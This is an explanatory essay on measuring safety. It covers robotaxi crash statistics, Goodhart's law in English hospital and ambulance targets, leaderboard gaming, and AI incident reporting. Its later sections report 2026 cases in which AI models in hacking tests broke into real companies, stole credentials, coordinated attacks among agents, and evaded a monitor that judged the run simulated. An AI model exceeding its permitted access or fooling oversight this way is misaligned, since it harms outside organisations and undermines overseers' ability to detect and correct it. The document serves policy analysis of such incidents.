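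Some of Tesla's critics make the opposite mistake. Electrek reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, about four times the human rate. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, which implies a human rate of about 4.4, close to the rate of police-reported crashes. But the federal order also covers some crashes that few people would report to police. Tesla's robotaxis may well be worse than human drivers, but to find out, someone would have to screen the 14 crashes as Teoh and colleagues did.

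### Deaths and the 275-million-mile calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US traffic death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

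Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but the calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo didn't cause that crash, but its method counts crashes regardless of fault, as the human benchmark does. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

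The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for a service that mainly uses city streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six such involvements by June 2026. One or none would be good evidence that it was safer, since a fleet with the human rate would have so few only about 2% of the time. Two would fall just short of the usual 5% standard, since such a fleet would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and includes them with serious injuries.

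Rarer outcomes and smaller differences take more miles to measure. In 2020, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* described 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in the car as enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. Waymo has since driven enough driverless miles to compare rarer outcomes. Its published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 predicted by the benchmark. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is at least about 85% if the benchmark is right. Injury crashes involving pedestrians (7 against an expected 93) and cyclists (9 against 65) are also too far below the benchmark for chance to explain.

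More miles on the same streets won't remove any remaining doubt about these outcomes, because that doubt is about the benchmark. The comparison also covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to include them.

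## English hospital and ambulance targets, and Goodhart's law

A company that wants a better disengagement rate can test its driverless cars on easier roads. Managers of English hospitals and ambulance services in the 2000s had a stronger reason to improve their numbers, because they could lose their jobs if they missed a target. Some organisations altered their records, but there is good evidence that one of the targets saved lives.

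### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure tends to become less informative once people are rewarded for improving it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

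In the *regressional* variant, picking the highest scorers selects partly for luck. If real quality and luck contribute equally to the variation in test scores, a product that scores 20 points above average is typically 10 points better than average. In the *extremal* variant, the measure stops working outside the range in which people checked it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage.

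The *causal* variant occurs when acting on a measure changes the conditions that made it useful. Planners who choose a site based on its wind records may build so many windmills there that they slow the wind. In the *adversarial* variant, other people use the measure for their own ends. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

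### Rewarding one of two tasks

People can also game a measure without falsifying anything, by neglecting work that it leaves out. In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Paying more for a well-measured task can draw effort away from the rest, so the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

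Suppose an eye clinic has ten hours of doctors' time a day to divide between new patients and follow-up appointments. Doctors see the most urgent cases first, so each extra hour adds less benefit. Suppose the benefit from each kind of appointment is the square root of the hours spent on it. A clinic that values both equally spends five hours on each, for a total benefit of √5 + √5, or about 4.5. The government then rewards only new appointments, and the clinic starts to give them three times as much weight as follow-ups. It now spends nine hours on new patients and one on follow-ups. The benefit to new patients rises from about 2.2 to 3, but the total, still counting both equally, falls to 3 + 1 = 4.

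The same kind of reward can help if the clinic has been neglecting new patients. Spending one hour on new patients and nine on follow-ups also gives a total of 4, and a reward that moved the clinic to an even split would raise the total to about 4.5.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that a major English hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which had no target. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

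### Star ratings and the reported improvement

From 2001, the government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for organisations in England's National Health Service (NHS). Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror". The ratings combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted as "key". A bad rating publicly embarrassed the organisation and made its managers more likely to lose their jobs.

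From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some reached only 40%. The target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people used the departments.

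### Altered ambulance times

Ambulance response times depend on traffic and distance, so the number of calls at each response time should fall fairly smoothly from seven minutes to nine. Some services instead recorded a spike at eight minutes, followed by a sudden drop. The health inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their records to bring times below eight minutes. For example, a service that reached 700 of 1,000 calls in time, and another 60 within the next minute, could raise its reported rate from 70% to 75% by altering 50 of those 60 times.

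Services also had some control over which calls counted. The share of emergency calls they classed as immediately life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and the rules were unclear about when the clock started. Critics alleged that some services had moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would leave rural patients waiting longer. Such moves are harder to judge than falsified records, because putting ambulances closer to most of the calls might save more lives overall.

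Bevan and Hood found that services tried to meet the 75% target but not to exceed it. Services gained nothing by exceeding it. Pass/fail limits often have this effect. Raising each organisation's limit to match its latest performance could remedy this, but managers who expect a harder target next year have a reason to hold back this year, as factory directors did in the Soviet Union.

### How hospitals met the four-hour target

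Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which could delay help for other emergencies. Under a separate target, patients who needed admission had to get a bed within 12 hours, and inspectors found trolleys in hallways that had been relabelled as beds.

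Patient surveys offer a check on the official figures. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said the same, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but they had no target to meet. The rise in the survey figure therefore suggests a real improvement, though smaller than hospitals reported.

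A 2005 study by Locker and Mason found that departures from emergency departments peaked at the four-hour limit. This peak was much less pronounced than the ambulance spike and is harder to interpret, because staff can admit or discharge a patient after 3 hours and 55 minutes without falsifying anything. The patient may have received a faster decision, a worse one or both.

### What the four-hour target did to patients

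To find out which, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, hospitals that missed the target in a given week faced a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed over four hours, more than twice the average payment for treating one. They found a very large spike in departures just before four hours. They also looked for invented times by checking whether the final digits were evenly spread, and estimated that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. False records are therefore an unlikely explanation for the spike in 2011–13, but this doesn't rule out that hospitals altered records in the early 2000s.

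The target covered every hospital in England, and nobody had systematic records of waits from before it began, so Gruber and colleagues could not directly compare waits with and without it. They assumed the target had no effect on waits shorter than 180 minutes or longer than 400 minutes, and fitted a smooth curve to those waits to estimate what the waits in between would have been without the target. Actual waits in that range were 21 minutes shorter on average than estimated, a fall of 8%. Patients whose waits the target had brought within the limit waited 59 minutes less.

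Estimating the effect on deaths also required adjusting for which patients left earlier because of the target. People who would otherwise have stayed past four hours tend to be sicker, so adding them to the group that leaves earlier raises that group's death rate even if the target harms nobody. Suppose that, without the target, 2% of patients who leave between three and four hours die within 30 days, compared with 4% of those who leave later. If a third of the earlier group are now patients who would have left later, its expected death rate is (2/3 × 2%) + (1/3 × 4%), or about 2.7%. If only 2.3% actually die, the target has cut deaths in that group by about 14%.

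Observed 30-day mortality among affected patients was 0.4 percentage points (14%) lower than expected. A year after the visit, the reduction was about 3%.

The same study found clear signs of gaming. The target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, and the extra patients received little additional treatment on the wards, so hospitals seem to have admitted many of them just to meet the target. Total costs rose by about 5%. Assuming that the benefit lasted only a year, Gruber and colleagues estimated a cost of $43,000 per year of life saved, which is low by American standards and slightly above the British benchmark.

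Faster treatment, rather than the extra admissions, seems to have saved these lives. Deaths fell most among patients with the most severe diagnoses. Their waits had shortened the most, but they were no more likely than others to be among the extra admissions. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but the reduction in deaths hardly changed. A later study of over 5 million English patients, covered in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*, also linked long waits to deaths, with one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission.

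The mortality result depends on the patients whom hospitals moved forward being typical of those who would have stayed past four hours. They were similar in age and equally likely to have arrived by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, so the estimated benefit is, if anything, too small. The study measured only the effect of the pressure itself, because the extra staff and computer systems that hospitals had introduced to meet the target were already in place.

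### England and the rest of the United Kingdom

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also have public health services, but their governments did not publish star ratings or impose the same penalties for poor performance. Bevan and Hood treat this difference as a natural experiment for another English target, the maximum wait for planned hospital treatment. At the end of March 2003, hospitals in England reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months. In Scotland, 10% of waiting patients had waited that long, compared with 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and these countries had generally not improved since 2000.

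Some of the English figures were false. In 2001, government auditors reported that nine NHS organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. But cheating would have had to be very widespread to explain the whole gap between England and the other countries, and later spot checks found deliberate misreporting at only three of 41 organisations.

A gamed measure can therefore still improve the outcome. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Neither happened overall with the four-hour target, probably because shorter waits help emergency patients directly and hospitals had neglected waiting times. The case for the ambulance target is weaker, since a third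 of services had altered the records that showed the improvement. For an AI company, the equivalent of the four-hour target would be an indicator easier to improve by making the product safer than by changing the records.

### Defences against gaming and their costs

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but make them harder to game. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) surveys ways to do this and the drawbacks of each.

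Adding measures can protect work that a single target leaves out. A limit on delays to follow-up appointments might have saved the sight of some of the eye patients. But every new measure costs money to collect and gives people something else to game, and a long list makes it harder for staff to know what matters. More measures also don't help if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. Even with about 50 kinds of target, a hospital's star rating was unrelated to the quality of its adult intensive care.

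Auditors can check whether reported figures are accurate. The NHS had many inspectors but no systematic audit of the data behind the ratings. When the Audit Commission made spot checks in 2002, it found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of the 41 organisations it visited. Audits take skilled staff time, and a government that gets credit for good figures has little reason to pay for them.

Hospitals could bring in extra staff for the measured period only because they knew when it was, so measuring randomly chosen weeks would prevent this. Inspectors who visit can also talk to employees, who often know what the figures leave out. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely completed a visit without a useful tip from staff. But occasional visits can miss a cheat for years. If inspectors visit a random tenth of organisations each year, each organisation has a 59% chance of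 going five years without a visit, so the penalty for cheating has to be large.

A regulator can also change the measure without notice, or choose its details after the period has ended. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988, but Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the threshold, he would have kept his numbers below it. When measures are secret, however, staff may not know what to aim for, feedback comes late, and whoever chooses the measure can favour some organisations over others. The measures also tend to leak as people see who gets rewarded. The regulator would also need to keep some measures fixed so that it could compare one year with the next. In AI testing, an attacker held out of training, like the one in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, serves a similar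 purpose to a secret measure.

### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.

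Choosing the best of many scores is subject to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Each score reflects the model's real level plus luck in who voted and what they asked, so the top score tends to overstate the model's real level. If 27 identical models each had a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 20 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference was only statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from the noise.

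The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. This is a good objection, because some of the variation between real versions reflects differences in quality, and a company that releases its best version isn't cheating. Several of the researchers behind the simulation work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

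Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, still allows companies to test several private versions of a model. But Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. This should remove most of the advantage from luck, because a version that was lucky in private testing is no more likely than any other to be lucky again.

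New votes do not correct for a developer tuning its model to please the site's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test designed to resemble the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the effect on the live ranking could differ. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every private score, which would let readers see how many versions a company tried before reaching its ranking.

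## Incident reporting in aviation and in AI law

English ambulance managers could lose their jobs over bad figures, and some services altered their records. American aviation has a reporting system designed to remove that motive by giving people who report their own mistakes some protection from punishment. The system has produced much useful safety information, but not a reliable measure of how safe flying is. The same difficulty applies to new laws that require AI companies to report incidents, and to the announcements several companies made in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems.

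### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after its pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

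The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to fill that gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for it, but NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their own mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can report events they think compromised safety.

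Federal rules quoted by NASA (2016) bar the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually still avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

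ASRS received 94,302 reports in 2017, or more than 1,800 a week, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Linda Connell, its director at the time, told InvestigateWest in an earlier interview that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days. They fully processed only about 20%, contacting the person who filed each report, summarising it and adding it to a public database. General Aviation News (2019) reported that staff remove identifying details and destroy the original reports.

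NASA uses the reports to send safety alerts, publish a monthly newsletter and study particular hazards. The reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" procedure, under which crews avoid non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. A report can be valuable even if nobody knows how common the problem is. For example, one pilot's account of a confusing runway sign may be enough to get the sign changed.

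### Why the reports don't give a rate

NASA warns users of the database that the number of reports about a problem can't show how common it is. Reporting is voluntary, and some events give people much more reason to report than others. A pilot who fears a penalty for straying from an assigned altitude has more to gain from filing than one who was dangerously tired but broke no rule. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, notes that people nevertheless often treat the reports as a statistically valid dataset.

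The count gives a minimum. If NASA receives reports of 500 separate near misses, there were at least 500, but there may have been 600 or 50,000. A rise to 700 the next year could mean that flying got more dangerous or that more pilots heard about the protection for those who report.

Accidents are different because operators are required to report them. They must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) if someone dies or is seriously hurt, or if the aircraft is substantially damaged. They must also report certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB investigates and publishes its findings. Because crashes are hard to hide and the FAA estimates how many hours aircraft fly, the NTSB can calculate a meaningful accident rate.

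Fatal airline accidents are so rare that waiting for them would be a poor way to discover hazards. NASA (2017) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a complement to accident investigation, focused on the events that precede the most severe accidents. Aviation needs both, but only the accident records support a claim that flying has become safer.

### Hospitals that report more errors

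Evidence from hospitals suggests that a high number of reports isn't always a bad sign. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Contrary to her expectation, units whose nurses thought more highly of their manager had higher recorded error rates. An observer who hadn't seen the error rates found that staff in those units talked about mistakes more openly. Edmondson concluded that these units were probably revealing more of their errors rather than making more.

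Eight units is a small sample. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) found no significant association between reporting rates and mortality in English hospitals. A regulator that penalised the hospitals with the most reports would therefore have little reason to think it was penalising the most dangerous ones, and it would give all hospitals an incentive to report less.

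### What the AI laws require

The European Union, California and New York have all written incident-reporting duties for AI companies.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National regulators | Tied to rules on high-risk systems, which the EU has moved to postpone |
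| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Applies to companies that signed |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | Takes effect in January 2027 |

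Article 73 applies to companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states backed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, Article 73 will cover few systems.

A separate article requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. As with the EU's rules for software flaws, each deadline starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved, which favours companies that monitor badly.

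California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's *weights* (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work) and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described such a risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

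The California Legislature exempted these reports from public-records requests. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information for the legislature and governor. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Neither EU rule requires regulators to publish a count, so buyers are unlikely to see official figures from any of these duties before 2027.

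### An attack below California's threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board the models were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack.

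A state official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody had been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. LawAI, which studies AI law, reached a similar conclusion about state reporting laws and added that even a mandatory report would contain very little. Under SB 53, a developer must report the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved its internal use of the model. It doesn't have to disclose how it discovered the incident or how many test runs it had searched.

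A high reporting threshold has some merit, since early federal reports on driverless cars included a lot of trivial contact. But aviation combines its threshold for accidents with a channel for everything less serious, ASRS, and California has no equivalent for AI. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

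### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

Hugging Face, one of the victims, was the first company to notice the intrusion. It stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing, KQED reported. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 then prompted Anthropic to search its past cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its search on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents the next day, notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

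In each incident, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to find a hidden piece of information. A configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

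The search had missed some runs. In August, while assembling records for METR to investigate, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other case as severe.

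Irregular, a security company, built the tests in all four incidents. Meta said on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. The model guessed passwords in one case and found exposed credentials in the other two. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Irregular told Sabin that all the relevant AI companies had known since late July. For about seven weeks, anyone comparing public announcements would therefore have seen no incidents at Google and assumed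 there had been none. The statements from Meta and Google, as reported, did not include the number of test runs either company had reviewed.

The TWA crash suggests that when an incident goes unreported, others also miss a chance to prevent a similar one. If someone had noticed Anthropic's January incident at the time and warned Irregular's other customers, those customers might have checked their internet connections before the incidents that spring.

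### What "four incidents" counts

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, because the four attacks by Opus 4.7 on the same company count as one incident. Counting each computer that installed the malicious package would give at least 15. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't make several events a single incident. Woodward is right, since each company whose systems the models entered has its own damage to repair, but a developer fixing the cause can reasonably treat the events together.

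Outside databases have the same problem. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor that seems to have two entries for the same Meta event, both with AI-written summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered another company's internal systems.

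Even an agreed count needs a suitable denominator. The six runs that Anthropic found in July were about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 it had searched. All seven were about one in 69 million of the 481 million transcripts in the wider search. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower only because Anthropic had added many more records, many of them from work that had nothing to do with hacking. A buyer can't use either figure to estimate how likely a model is to attack a real company when it has a hacking task and an open internet connection. To make that estimate possible, Anthropic would have to publish how many times it ran the misconfigured tests. For example, if it ran the Opus 4.7 test 40 times, the model attacked the real company in 10% of runs, but if it ran the test 40,000 times, the rate was 0.01%.

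Britain's AI Security Institute did publish a suitable denominator, the number of test runs, for an incident in its own tests. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In ten runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two models would also require the number of runs for each.

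The institute's 8% and Irregular's "fewer than 1 in 10,000" simulations are consistent. The institute counted runs of a single challenge in which it had deliberately given its agents internet access, while Irregular counted across a much broader set of simulations. Quoted alone, Irregular's figure would make the behaviour seem extremely rare, and the institute's would make it seem routine.

A count of incidents also doesn't measure their severity. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a problem with its models' behaviour. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. The count had risen only from three to four, but the company's view of the first three had changed considerably.

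Anthropic's later simulations are more useful for judging whether newer models behave better. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm a real target.

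### How better monitoring raises the count

The number of incidents a company reports equals the number that happen, multiplied by the share it detects and the share of detected incidents it discloses. The figures below are for an imaginary company that improves its monitoring while its models become safer.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 1 million | 2 million |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 80 |
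| Share detected | 30% | 75% |
| Share of detected incidents disclosed | 80% | 80% |
| Reported incidents | 24 | 48 |
| Reported incidents per million runs | 24 | 24 |
| Actual incidents per million runs | 100 | 40 |

Reported incidents double while actual incidents fall by a fifth. Dividing by the number of runs helps, since the reported rate then stays level, but it still hides a 60% fall in the actual rate. A rival with 200 incidents that detects 5% of them and discloses 80% of those would report eight. It would look six times safer than the first company in its second year, despite having two and a half times as many incidents.

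Anthropic's record is a small real example. The company discovered no such incidents in the first half of 2026 and four in July and August, but the first occurred in January and others go back to April. The jump in July came from the search. Publishing both dates for each incident would let readers see this. A company that announces the results of a large search should expect its count to go up.

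A company can estimate the share of incidents it detects by planting artificial ones, as Anthropic did when it tested its internal monitoring. In the second year above, the company could divide its 60 detected incidents by 75% to get the actual total of 80. This doesn't correct for incidents that the company detects but doesn't report. An outsider with access to the records could check for those. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and permission to question its staff.

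Planted incidents must also be as hard to detect as real ones. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July, they caught two but missed the Mythos 5 attack, the one that most concerned the company. Based on the model's written reasoning, the monitor judged that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed.

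## What regulators could require of AI deployers

Few laws require companies to publish figures on the safety or security of their AI systems, and most laws on advanced AI apply to developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but doesn't prescribe any measurements. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to state accuracy figures in their instructions to deployers, but the EU has moved to postpone its high-risk rules.

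Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants to post the results of a yearly independent bias audit, including how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, and found audits from only 18. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. A regulator that wants reports from deployers should therefore first publish a list of the deployers that must file them.

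### The three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Bill | Who would test models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Independent verification organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
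| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up this autumn, has already told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

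All three bills are mainly about developers and very large harms. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) set a threshold for catastrophic risk much like California's: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. If an airline's assistant gave strangers the passport details of 10,000 passengers, the harm would not reach that threshold. Rules for ordinary deployers would probably have to come from the states or from a separate federal law.

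### The FTC and the word "secure"

The FTC can already act against companies that mislead their customers. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands on October 14, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With these documents, the FTC could compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC has not announced any findings.

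Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people and is important enough to affect what they do. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A precise figure is easy to check against these rules. For example, Workado advertised 98% accuracy, and the FTC could point to tests that found 53%.

"Secure" is harder to check because a company can reply that it meant "reasonably secure", or that nobody takes advertising so literally. The FTC has sometimes acted against vague assurances anyway. In 2002 it settled charges that Microsoft had overstated the security of Passport, its online login service, although there had been no known breach. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that nobody yet knows how to secure AI agents completely. A vendor that calls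 its agent "secure" and means that it can't be hijacked therefore has no reasonable basis for the claim.

Because the FTC can act against deceptive claims, a company's lawyers will usually prefer a vague word that is hard to disprove to a figure that may turn out to be wrong. The FTC also has little power over a company that makes no claims. A reporting rule could address both problems by requiring all companies to report the same measurements and protecting those that measured honestly, even if later tests give different results.

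### Choosing the figures

Without such a rule, companies measure different things. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by spring 2026. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of work. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors. Google's model card contained no figure. Meta's separate guardrail software cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% when Meta tested it on a public benchmark. A buyer can't rank the four developers from these results.

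A regulator could require all companies to report their attack success rate, live failure rate, number of incidents and time to contain them. These four figures won't suit every product, but companies that choose their own, as FedRAMP allows, can pick the ones that make them look good. Companies should therefore be free to add figures but not to drop any of these four.

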